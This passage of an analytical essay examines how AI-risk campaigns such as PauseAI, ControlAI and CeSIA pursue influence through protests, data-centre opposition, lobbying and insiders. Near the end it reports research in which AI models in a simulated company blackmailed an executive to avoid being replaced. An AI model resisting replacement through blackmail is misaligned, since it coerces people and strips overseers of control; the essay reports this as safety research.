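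Rankings of average opinion are also a poor guide to recruitment. A message can build an organisation by moving a tiny minority to act, even if nearly everyone else is indifferent to it. One British adult in a thousand is more than 50,000 people, and PauseAI UK runs on a core of about 20 volunteers. Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction, for example, coincided with PauseAI's best week for sign-ups. Such a message is much less useful to a group that wants a million marchers or a bloc of voters, who have to come from the public at large.

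### The fight over data centres

The data centres that train and run AI models have mobilised more people than any other complaint about AI. In a Gallup poll in early 2026, 71% of Americans opposed having one built in their area, while 53% opposed living near a nuclear power plant. Republicans, Democrats and independents all opposed data centres, mostly because of water, energy, land, noise and pollution, or because nobody had asked for the community's consent.

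Rogers and colleagues report that more than 500 organisations from 47 states have joined the Stop Data Centers Coalition. New York's State Assembly has passed what could become the first statewide moratorium on data centre construction, and Seattle adopted a moratorium after residents sent the city council over 96,000 emails. Emailing takes far less effort than marching, but that is still a large response in a field where a protest of 1,000 people in London was a record.

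On 3 November 2026, opponents won nearly every local ballot measure on data centres, Political Wire reported. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. The places that voted aren't typical of the country, since a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already strong. The votes are still better evidence of how much people care about the issue than any opinion poll, because people had to turn out and choose. Opponents talked about utility bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B, a news site that covers Black communities. The same environmental harms topped Social Change Lab's index.

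Opponents of data centres have a great advantage because each project needs permission from people they can reach. In 2021 Meta wanted to build a data centre on farmland outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people. It would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. Residents put up posters and organised a petition, and Extinction Rebellion activists occupied the council building. The council approved the project that December. But the government soon halted new developments of that size, a party opposed to the data centre won a majority on the council, and the Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed. Meta gave up in July 2022. The council, the government and the Senate could each stop or delay the project alone, so campaigners could continue after losing a vote.

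Ireland also had a pause, but it did not follow a comparable political victory. Campaigners united around a moratorium bill in parliament, but the pause came in 2021 from the electricity grid operator, which stopped connecting data centres around Dublin because it feared blackouts. It lapsed in December 2025. Rogers and colleagues point out that nobody had voted for the pause, so campaigners had no political win to defend. AI companies might likewise pause for a few weeks after a security breach, as OpenAI did, and start again when the immediate problem has gone.

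Uruguay is a less encouraging precedent for people who want to slow AI down. Campaigners there went to court in 2022 and learned that Google's planned data centre would use two million gallons of drinking water a day, in a country short of water. Google made the project smaller, gave up water cooling and built it. This protected the water supply, as the campaigners wanted, but anyone who had joined them to limit computing power would have gained only a somewhat smaller data centre.

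If a town blocks a data centre, developers can train their models in another town or country. If enough towns refuse, construction will cost more and take longer, which could slow the growth of computing power. But existing data centres would keep running, and developers would keep finding ways to train better models on the same chips. A moratorium on new data centres is therefore no substitute for an international pause, though it might make one less costly for companies to accept, because they would have less spare capacity to leave idle.

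### Broad coalitions and movement drift

In June 2025 Social Change Lab complained in Waging Nonviolence that protests about AI were "disparate and localized" and had not joined up as the climate movement had. They have begun to do so, and IPPR describes a growing coalition in Britain that covers extreme risks, copyright, children's safety and QuitGPT, a campaign to give up ChatGPT. At the London Book Fair, visitors carried a book called *Don't Steal This Book* as part of a campaign by authors for stronger copyright law, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates*.

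PauseAI's alliance with Pull the Plug, which produced the joint London march of February 2026, belongs to the same trend. The environmental charity Global Action Plan supported the march and coordinated two days of protests around Britain against data centres that weekend. *UK activists plan protests over climate, social impacts of AI data centres* (Jessop, 2026) linked those protests to a growing international backlash. The march reached people whom a PauseAI newsletter wouldn't. The marchers whom Transformer asked about Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon that same week hadn't been following the story.

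Supporters of a broad coalition start from these numbers. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns about jobs and children would make AI a more salient issue, that politicians would then face demand for regulation, and that this demand could help pass structural measures against the larger risks. The first two steps are believable, but the third depends on the public accepting the experts' remedy for a problem it didn't have in mind.

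A campaign about a narrow harm has helped produce a broad law before. Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, killed herself in 2017 after seeing large amounts of content about self-harm online, and her father's campaign helped build support for the Online Safety Act. The Act went far beyond such content, giving a regulator wide duties and powers over online platforms, and the government later extended it to cover AI chatbots. But the Act still regulates what reaches users, and expanding it further in that direction won't limit which AI models a company may train.

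Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that safety advocates who build a mass movement will lose control of it. In Leicht's view, the wider public has other complaints about AI, and other political actors know how to use those complaints to decide what the movement demands. This movement drift is more likely if extinction really is the concern that moves people least, as the message tests suggest, because the share of members who joined because of extinction would then shrink as the coalition grew.

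An organiser in PauseAI's Australian chapter estimates that about half of recruits care more about other harms than about extinction. This is one person's impression from one country, but it is striking for a group whose name and statement are about a pause. Suppose a broad appeal brings in 100 people, half of whom mainly want to prevent extinction. An appeal about extinction alone would have to bring in more than 50 people to recruit more with that priority, and neither ranking suggests that this would be easy. But the broad appeal would also leave the group with 50 members who might prefer to work on something else.

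Whether those 50 can change the group's aim depends on who makes the decisions. PauseAI relies on its charter, which leaves strategy to the directors and holds every chapter to the same mission, so new members can't vote to drop the demand for a pause. The charter gives less protection against changes in how volunteers spend their time. They can skip the chapter's lobbying for a treaty and attend its protests about jobs, and a chapter leader with monthly targets will notice which events draw more people.

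PauseAI has no control over its allies. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies to decide what happens to AI, and an assembly might well choose rules on jobs and data centres over a pause. In the autumn the two groups marched separately, two weeks apart, with different demands. That may be the safest kind of alliance for PauseAI, since each group can bring supporters to the other's marches without endorsing its programme. But it also lets politicians choose between two lists of demands, and a promise to restrict data centres could satisfy one group's supporters while giving the other's nothing.

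Funding can also cause drift. A climate funder has good reason to pay for campaigns against data centres, but no particular reason to fund a push for a treaty on AI training. A movement as short of funds as PauseAI will be tempted to choose the campaigns that attract grants. If the industry switched to clean power and stopped using drinking water, those funders would have most of what they wanted.

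Data centres can also split a coalition. Waging Nonviolence's *The fight over data centers is dividing the labor movement* reports that blue-collar and white-collar workers are increasingly on opposite sides, because building data centres employs construction workers. An alliance that campaigns against data centres, the most popular grievance, may lose the building unions, whose members might have supported limits on AI for other reasons.

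The Engagious groups suggest some demands that could keep such a coalition united. In the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The August script had a similar list, including government tests of AI systems, mandatory reports of incidents, an emergency "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips and more local say over data centres. Conservatives accepted these specific measures more readily than "more regulation", which made them think of bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

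None of those measures is a pause. The nearest thing to support for one came from conservative men who feared that China would keep developing AI if the United States restrained itself. Most of them favoured a binding international agreement as a way to constrain China. PauseAI also asks for such an agreement, but its aim is to prevent extinction.

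## How voters' letters and briefings reach legislators

People in a focus group can favour an international agreement without any politician hearing about it. Da Rui and Fournes think that even a politician who hears the case and accepts it will usually do nothing. In their hypothetical example, a policy expert gives a member of the European Parliament (MEP) an excellent briefing on catastrophic risk from AI, and she more or less believes it. But acting on it would mean opposing an industry that her own government is courting, and moving before colleagues who would rather wait to see who ends up looking foolish. The voters who write to her raise other issues, so she sets the briefing aside and works on those.

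In their second scenario, the legislator gets the same briefing, but voters have been contacting her about AI for six months and she expects them to remember it at the next election. Now she can take the political risk of acting on it. Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares politicians to fund managers, who keep their clients if they lose money when the whole market falls but go broke if they lose it on an unusual bet. A politician who warns about superintelligence before anyone else does is taking a similar risk, and visible support from voters makes it look safer.

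The only real example given is Saskia Bricmont's remark in Brussels that she agreed with PauseAI but wanted more public support. The lack of support may have been her real reason for not committing herself, or a polite excuse. A better test would be to brief many politicians who have heard little about AI from voters, and count how many act. ControlAI has done nearly that in Britain.

### From a briefing to a bill

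Under what it calls the Direct Institutional Plan, ControlAI drafts policies against superintelligence, tries to brief everyone involved in making law, and asks each of them to take a public position. In Britain, about three advisers started in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. They began with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). Andrea gives no count, but Westminster and the devolved legislatures have roughly 1,700 members.

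García Martínez recounts in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one adviser had briefed over 70 UK lawmakers by mid-May 2025, split fairly evenly between MPs, peers and devolved members. ControlAI has since raised the total to over 150 and has also briefed the prime minister's office. If the outreach reached every lawmaker, about one in eleven took a meeting.

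*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports that 48.5% of the parliamentarians who had not already backed ControlAI's campaign did so after being briefed. Members of a community that some ControlAI staff founded wrote the assessment, and they declare this as a conflict of interest. The assessment counts 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, of whom 93 sat at Westminster, split about equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in devolved legislatures. It gives the 125 as 8.9% of all parliamentarians, but that percentage implies a total of about 1,400, which is roughly the membership of Westminster alone. The 93 Westminster signatories are closer to 7% of that membership.

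Signatures came quickly at first. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported more than 100 in December 2025. In August 2026, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* still reported "over 125". Growth therefore seems to have slowed after May, even though the Hugging Face breach had put AI in the news. The advisers may have moved on to promoting a bill.

The statement these politicians signed is milder than ControlAI's own aim. It describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and cites experts who warn of extinction, but its only demand is that the UK deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The promise was in Labour's 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy.

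Voters' letters seem to have produced few of these signatures. ControlAI's UK subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, and lgonza estimates that 5 to 10 politicians signed because of them, or about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. On that estimate, the emails account for 4% to 8% of the signatures. ControlAI tells visitors to its website that lawmakers support the campaign partly because of "thousands of messages from people like you". The emails may also have made politicians more willing to accept a meeting, but nobody has measured this effect.

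These figures fit poorly with da Rui and Fournes' invented MEP. About half of the real politicians whom ControlAI persuaded to take a meeting took some action afterwards, with hardly any voters involved. But politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation, and signing a statement is a small commitment. Voter support could still matter for larger commitments.

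Those steps began with questions and debates. In December 2025 a minister answered a written question about superintelligence, accepting that it "must be taken seriously" and pointing to the UK AI Security Institute's research (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). ControlAI takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords. On 8 January 2026, one peer urged ministers in the Lords to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and push for an international ban (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Ministers did not adopt these proposals, and in February the government told the Lords it would legislate "where necessary" without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026)). By July it was promoting a "regulation for growth Bill" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

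Proposing an amendment is a bigger step for a politician than giving a speech, because an amendment can change the law. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed one to a cybersecurity bill, with ControlAI's help and the backing of 11 MPs from three parties. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* notes that it could also have put the first definition of superintelligence into law. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, later proposed a similar power in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected the idea.

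On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. It would ban any AI system able to seriously damage Britain's security by neutralising or getting round the human authorities in charge, and require monitoring of the "precursors" needed to build one (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to back the bill and to seek a global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026) and was "exploring" narrower measures instead (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

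The request for a ban had at least 70 supporters at Westminster, compared with 93 for the milder statement. ControlAI lost less support than one might expect when it asked for more, although by then the breach had made a ban easier to defend. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out that backbenchers' bills very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them so little time. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was scheduled for 13 November. Sobel argued that the bill would at least force the government to confront the threat.

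On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, adopted part of what the September letter asked for. He told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a G20 agreement on AI, and said it was "unbelievable" how fast the issue had gained prominence since July (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He cited a warning from the AI Security Institute and a recent cyberattack, not the 70 lawmakers. His plan includes human control, openness about risks and independent checks on developers, but no ban, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

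### How ControlAI compares with other campaigns

lgonza set ControlAI beside eight other British campaigns. In signatures per year it does very well, with about 94. Zero Hour, a small group with a climate and nature bill, averaged 45. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, won over 87 MPs in about a year. Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, signed within ten days of its launch.

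However, parliamentarians' signatures are a poor guide to whether a law will pass. Zero Hour's bill has the backing of 246 parliamentarians, nearly twice ControlAI's total, but hasn't passed. The clearest legislative success was Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, launched in 2005 to demand a binding law on carbon emissions. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion in support. The government announced a climate bill after 18 months, and it became law in 2008.

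The Big Ask is the best evidence here for the missing-constituency argument, because it combined an expert proposal with a very large number of letters. It also had advantages that AI campaigners lack. Politicians of all parties already accepted that climate change was real, more than 100 organisations had joined the coalition, and David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, was competing with Labour for environmentally minded voters. A party leader who wants credit for an issue may move a government faster than any number of letters, although the letters help explain why Cameron wanted that credit.

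### PauseAI's lobbying

PauseAI relies more on voters and less on professional briefings. Its emailing tool, Activoice, lets a supporter send a personalised message to a representative in under a minute, and each national chapter chooses its own targets. The first campaign to use it, timed for the AI summit in India in early 2026, involved twelve chapters and sent thousands of emails to politicians in fourteen countries. A later French campaign about jobs sent an estimated 1,000 or more. PauseAI has not reported how many politicians answered or changed position, but it is setting up a database to log replies.

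Critics of such tools object that a flood of unpolished letters persuades nobody. Da Rui and Fournes answer that experts supply the argument, and the letters only need to show that voters care. That is sensible, but an email shows commitment because it takes effort to send, so a politician can learn less from one that a tool lets voters send in under a minute.

PauseAI's volunteers also meet politicians in person. The German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, about 6% of the chamber. In February 2026 PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament, hosted with the Czech MEP Ondřej Kolář. Eight of the Parliament's 720 members attended. Da Rui and Fournes credit the conference with leading Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who steered the EU's AI Act through the Parliament, to suggest extending the Act's code of practice towards limits on development beyond certain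 capability thresholds. According to PauseAI UK, he suggested that the code cover models used inside AI companies, a much smaller step. He may have held either view before the conference.

In December 2025, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, Parliament's second debating chamber. PauseAI UK had proposed the debate and helped to organise it, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. A debate there can't change the law, but a minister has to attend and reply. PauseAI UK then looked for MPs and peers to propose its own amendment to the cybersecurity bill, under which the AI Security Institute would be told about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways.

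| Step | ControlAI in the UK | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|
| Emails from the public | Over 10,000 | Thousands, in 14 countries |
| Politicians briefed | Over 150 | Over 40 in the Bundestag |
| Public statement | Over 125 signatories for regulation; over 70 for a ban | 63 UK politicians on the DeepMind letter |
| Debate | Two in the House of Lords | One in Westminster Hall |
| Amendment | Emergency shutdown powers, backed by 11 MPs | Reports of AI cyberattacks, seeking sponsors in spring 2026 |
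| Vote won | None reported | None reported |

### The letter to Google DeepMind

In August 2025, PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and said that 63 UK politicians had signed it. The letter accused the company of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that Google and other developers had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The complaint was about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also prompted the June protest outside DeepMind's office. TIME revealed in its article on the letter that the AI Security Institute had not been able to test the model before release. The institute did get early access to Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released that November.

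Da Rui and Fournes call this sequence notable but do not quite claim that the letter caused the change. It is reasonable to suspect that it did, because the letter was public, it embarrassed a company that cares about its standing in London, and the change closely matched the complaint.

Whether the letter made the difference depends on what Google would have done without it. Suppose, for illustration, that the institute had a 60% chance of early access to Gemini 3 Pro without the letter, and 80% with it. Given that it did get access, and assuming the letter can't have made Google less willing, the chance that the letter was responsible is

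(0.8 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 25%.

If the chance without the letter had been only 20%, the same formula would give 75%. The result depends on that chance, which nobody outside Google knows.

Some facts would help to estimate the chance that Google would have given the institute access without the letter. If Google agreed before August to share Gemini 3 Pro, the letter can't have been the reason. If the institute had routinely tested Google's earlier models before release, Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, and Google would probably have returned to its usual practice anyway. A statement from someone at Google or the institute who took part in the decision would be better still. None of this is public. The institute had tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude before their release in late 2024, which suggests a high chance of access without the letter, since Google may just have been catching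 up with its rivals.

The letter's effect on public knowledge is easier to establish, because it led to the article that revealed the missing test. Several of the MPs who signed it also spoke in the Westminster Hall debate four months later, but MPs willing to sign such a letter may well have spoken anyway.

Companies still give the institute early access to their models voluntarily and can withdraw it. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. A week earlier, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Companies evidently change their practice for reasons largely unrelated to open letters. Even a successful letter in 2025 would have secured only one test of one model.

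### Do letters and calls change votes?

To test whether contacting legislators influences them, political scientists have chosen at random which ones are contacted. For *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Daniel Bergan worked with two groups that wanted New Hampshire to pass a smoke-free workplace bill. Their supporters emailed some state legislators but not others. The emails substantially increased votes for the bill.

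Bergan and Richard Cole followed this in 2015 with *Call Your Legislator*, a similar experiment in Michigan on a school anti-bullying bill. Constituents called a random selection of legislators, who were then about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill than those who received no calls. If British MPs responded as strongly in a free vote, calls to all 650 would gain about 78 votes.

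Michigan's legislature has only 148 members, too few for the exact figure to be reliable. A simple comparison between two groups of 74 would have a margin of error of up to about 16 points, though adjusting for party and similar characteristics narrows it.

An experiment in New Mexico by Daniel Butler and David Nickerson suggests that contact might work because legislators often have to guess what voters want, and some will follow voters' opinions once they know them. Butler and Nickerson surveyed voters about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's representatives the results for their own districts. Those who received the results voted more in line with their constituents' opinions than those who didn't.

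The evidence for professional lobbying is weaker. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer report four field experiments in two American state legislatures in which lobbying had no detectable effect on legislators' positions. These results are relevant to ControlAI because its briefings resemble a lobbyist's visit more than a constituent's call. Its 48.5% success rate has no control group, so it is unclear how many of those politicians would have signed if ControlAI had just emailed them the statement. Quite a few might have, going by lgonza's numbers. At 48.5%, 160 meetings would yield about 78 signatures, so about 47 of the 125 signatories probably signed without first being persuaded in a meeting.

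Campaign donations can make it easier to get a meeting. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) had a political organisation request meetings with 191 congressional offices on behalf of campaign donors. The organisation told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors. The experiment did not measure whether access affected votes.

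### Whose preferences does policy follow?

A campaign can win over individual legislators and still lose if policy generally follows someone else's wishes. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among Americans with average incomes and those at the 90th percentile, scored the positions of major interest groups, and recorded whether the government adopted the change within four years.

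Gilens and Page found that average citizens' preferences seemed to matter when considered alone, but this influence almost vanished once the affluent and interest groups were taken into account. The estimated effect was 0.03 for average citizens, 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups, on scales that make the three roughly comparable. They also found a strong bias towards the status quo. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. This is discouraging for AI campaigners, because the safety rules that 80% of people supported in Gallup's poll require a new law, while the companies mostly need the law to stay as it is.

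Critics of the analysis point out that average and affluent Americans agree on most things, which makes it hard to tell whose opinion the government is following. Using the same data, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that the middle and the rich disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. On those, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir showed that the statistical model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and argued that it would tend to understate average citizens' influence even if that influence were substantial.

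The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary voters have no influence more than it weakens the finding about interest groups. AI regulation also differs from the typical proposal in the data, because many well-off people are worried about AI too. The main obstacle to regulation is more likely to be the organised industry than disagreement between rich and average voters.

### Against a well-funded industry

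Using British government records, lgonza found that ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. At the department responsible for AI, industry representatives outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. Google and DeepMind alone had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and ControlAI mostly approaches backbenchers, but ministers decide whether a bill gets parliamentary time.

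The 12-point effect would probably be much smaller for a bill to pause AI. The Michigan legislators were voting on school bullying, an issue on which few had made promises to a party or an industry, so a few calls could change their votes. On a bill that mattered to the government, British party managers would tell MPs how to vote, and most would obey. MPs would also hear from the bill's opponents about investment and competition with China.

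Voters' letters can still work against commercial opposition, since tobacco companies had every reason to fight the New Hampshire bill. But a New Hampshire representative has only about 3,400 constituents, so a few emails carry more weight there than with an MP who represents around 100,000 people. Districts in Michigan's lower house are nearly as large as British constituencies, which suggests that calls can still work at that scale when no industry opposes them.

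PauseAI UK hopes to make up for this with persistence. It would like 20 volunteers in every constituency, or 13,000 in all, to email their MP and attend meetings together. Its model is the American sugar industry. One politician who opposed that industry recalled five weeks of phone calls from people who made pumps, plugs and boxes for sugar producers. Those callers believed their jobs were at stake. Volunteers worried about extinction have a larger stake in principle, but no employer to organise them, and MPs have less reason to expect the issue to decide how these volunteers vote.

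Voters could gain influence relative to companies as AI draws more public attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that companies get their way most easily on technical questions that voters ignore, and lose much of that advantage once the public is paying attention. A single letter may count for less on a well-known issue, because the MP has already heard the arguments, but the threat of losing an election counts for more. America may be approaching that point. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate that month. But the question combined the two issues, and a politician could satisfy many of those voters by blocking a data centre.

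For now, letters and briefings are most likely to succeed with small measures that the industry barely notices and no party has taken a position on. PauseAI UK's amendment on reporting cyberattacks fits that description well. ControlAI's proposed ban does not, because it threatens the companies' central plan and the government has already refused it. It would pass only if ministers changed their minds or enough voters supported it that refusing would hurt the government politically. For comparison, 10,000 emails are a twentieth of the number of people who wrote to MPs for the Big Ask.

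## How insiders gain influence, and what access costs them

Ministers who refuse to back a bill still make many decisions about AI that never come to a vote, such as what government experts test, what negotiators ask for at a summit and whom the government hires. Voters can't easily influence these decisions because few people outside the ministry know about them. Charbel, the co-founder of CeSIA, guesses that about 90% of policy work inside administrations is largely invisible.

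### Three ways to handle a meeting

Charbel moved into policy from technical work and at first found private advising "alien and slightly distasteful". Charbel's early meetings followed an approach Charbel now calls the bazooka, in which the visitor delivers an entire prepared warning, whatever the official is working on, because there may never be another meeting. Technically trained newcomers often do this because they think very little time is left.

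A "useful assistant" finds out what the official is working on that month and helps with it, even if that work has little to do with catastrophic risk. The assistant might write a short note on a puzzling question or introduce the official to someone worth knowing. The assistant might also provide political cover, for example by pointing out that a phrase already appears in another government's document, so that the official can use it without risk.

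Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to the visitor's real concern. By then the visitor has become a trusted adviser. Charbel played this role after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Officials in ministers' private offices asked Charbel whether the announcement was just hype. Charbel told them that Anthropic is good at marketing and the model's abilities were somewhat exaggerated, but that the underlying trend was real. Officials who distrust a company are more likely to believe this from someone who has helped them before and doesn't work for the company.

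The bazooka suits a parliament better than a ministry because a parliament has far more people to try. If a blunt briefing wins over 30% of the people who hear it and puts off 20%, a campaigner who briefs 600 legislators gains 180 supporters and can do without the 120 who were put off. In an executive, Charbel thinks, only three or four people may matter, and they all know each other. The chance of briefing four of them without putting anyone off is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and anyone who is put off can warn the other three.

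CeSIA hasn't copied ControlAI's briefings of legislators because in France the president appoints the prime minister, who often isn't a member of parliament, and the EU's AI Act already covers much of what French legislators could do about AI. Charbel would rather speak to the two or three people in the executive who matter, and would assign a third of CeSIA's staff to parliament only if it had three times as many people. The same reasoning applies to the G7 and the OECD, where governments negotiate and there is no parliament to brief.

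Advisers also need repeated contact because a single conversation changes little. Charbel cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, of the most persuasive kind known, shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. Charbel infers that half an hour with a minister's chief of staff, who has twenty other priorities, achieves almost nothing. That may be too pessimistic, since officials who have never thought about losing control of AI may change their views more than voters with settled opinions. But repeated meetings require staff, and Charbel estimates that perhaps five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about these risks.

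### A change that outsiders can check

Charbel judges CeSIA's work partly by how often its recommendations appear in official documents. One public example involves the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in 2023. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs the process's questionnaire, in which organisations describe how they manage AI risks. Charbel reports that CeSIA made sure the revised questionnaire would cover whistleblower protection and the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable.

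The two versions support half of this account. The OECD's original *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had a question about classifying "unreasonable risks" but none about thresholds. In its revision, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, question 1A is about how an organisation defines the thresholds at which severe risks "may be considered 'unreasonable'" unless it adequately mitigates them. This is very close to Charbel's description, but no question mentions whistleblowers. The nearest is a request to describe staff training, with "confidential channels to report concerns" among the examples. Officials may have cut a fuller question, or Charbel may be counting this one.

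The threshold question also closely follows the wording of the promises that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, which its footnote cites. A useful assistant would borrow accepted language, but this makes CeSIA's influence harder to judge, because anyone revising the questionnaire might have borrowed the same phrase. The OECD (2026) credits both a pilot involving organisations from seven countries and "input from individual experts", but does not attribute particular questions to anyone. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects more generally to Charbel's measure. He argues that officials adopt language they already find acceptable, so an adviser they often quote may have adapted to them more than influenced them.

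The practical gain has been modest so far. When the new questionnaire launched in May 2026, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI but not Google or Anthropic. Answering is voluntary, and an organisation without formal thresholds can describe its decision-making instead. Still, if a company publishes a threshold, journalists and regulators can compare its later behaviour with it.

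### People placed inside government

Some people who fear advanced AI take government jobs instead of advising officials from outside. Horizon, Talos and ML4Good train people for work on AI policy or safety, and each has placed a few in relevant institutions. Charbel, who founded ML4Good, says about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni work in the field, including some at the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute. Many would probably have found such work anyway, since people who sign up for an AI safety course tend to be looking for it.

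A well-placed official can have far more access than any visitor. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, is head of AI safety at the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it.

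CAISI's experience in 2026 shows that expertise brings little influence when the people in power don't want it. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised Burns once worked for Anthropic, a company the administration disliked. Objections like this make such an institute harder to staff, because much of the expertise in frontier AI comes from the companies that build it. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left after three months.

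In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. That month the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, also used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. CAISI seems to have tested a model days earlier, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers and several business leaders had fought over.

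### Safety staff and dissenters inside companies

Other people who fear advanced AI work for the companies developing it. Transformer credits safety researchers with persuading companies to devote significant computing power to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend. Companies don't always keep such promises. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned the following May and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, ten months after making the promise.

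Critics call this safetywashing, meaning that a company uses its safety staff to look responsible while it builds more dangerous systems. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US complains that some people in AI safety still treat certain companies as "good guys" when all of them are in the same race. There is some evidence that a good reputation can hide weak practices. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated companies' risk management in 2024, and even the best, Anthropic, scored only 35%. A company that combined the best practices in the industry would have scored 59%. That gap is more informative than the distance from 100%, which depends on the scale SaferAI chose, because other companies were already using the practices that would have raised Anthropic's score to 59%.

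The best defence of working inside an AI company is that its researchers produce evidence others can use. Charbel now uses Anthropic's work on agentic misalignment, in which AI models in a simulated company sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, in all of their presentations to policymakers. Outsiders could have run similar tests on publicly available models, but Anthropic paid people to run them and let them publish the results. The work also makes Anthropic look candid, so it doesn't refute the charge of safetywashing, but research can be useful even if it improves the company's reputation.

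Staff who lose an internal argument can organise or leave. Charbel thinks employees could have great influence, because they can press chief executives, who have easy access to heads of state, to speak more frankly. Employees have the most power when the company can't replace them and nearly all of them agree. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. But they were defending their chief executive, and employees who want a company to slow down have usually been a minority.

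Smaller groups have had to rely on publicity. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to let staff raise safety concerns publicly without retaliation. Journalists had recently exposed OpenAI contract terms that threatened former employees' shares if they criticised the company, and OpenAI had just dropped them. Employees have since gained some legal protection. California's SB 53 protects those who report catastrophic risks, and the European Commission has launched a tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. By July 2026, more than a thousand employees had signed a letter about slowing AI development.

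Someone who resigns can speak freely but gives up any influence over the company's next model, and can only resign once. Resigning may still be worthwhile if many people hear the warning. PauseAI's best week for sign-ups coincided with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. But if the most worried researchers all leave, the companies' safety decisions will be made by people who are less worried.

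### What became of the early gains

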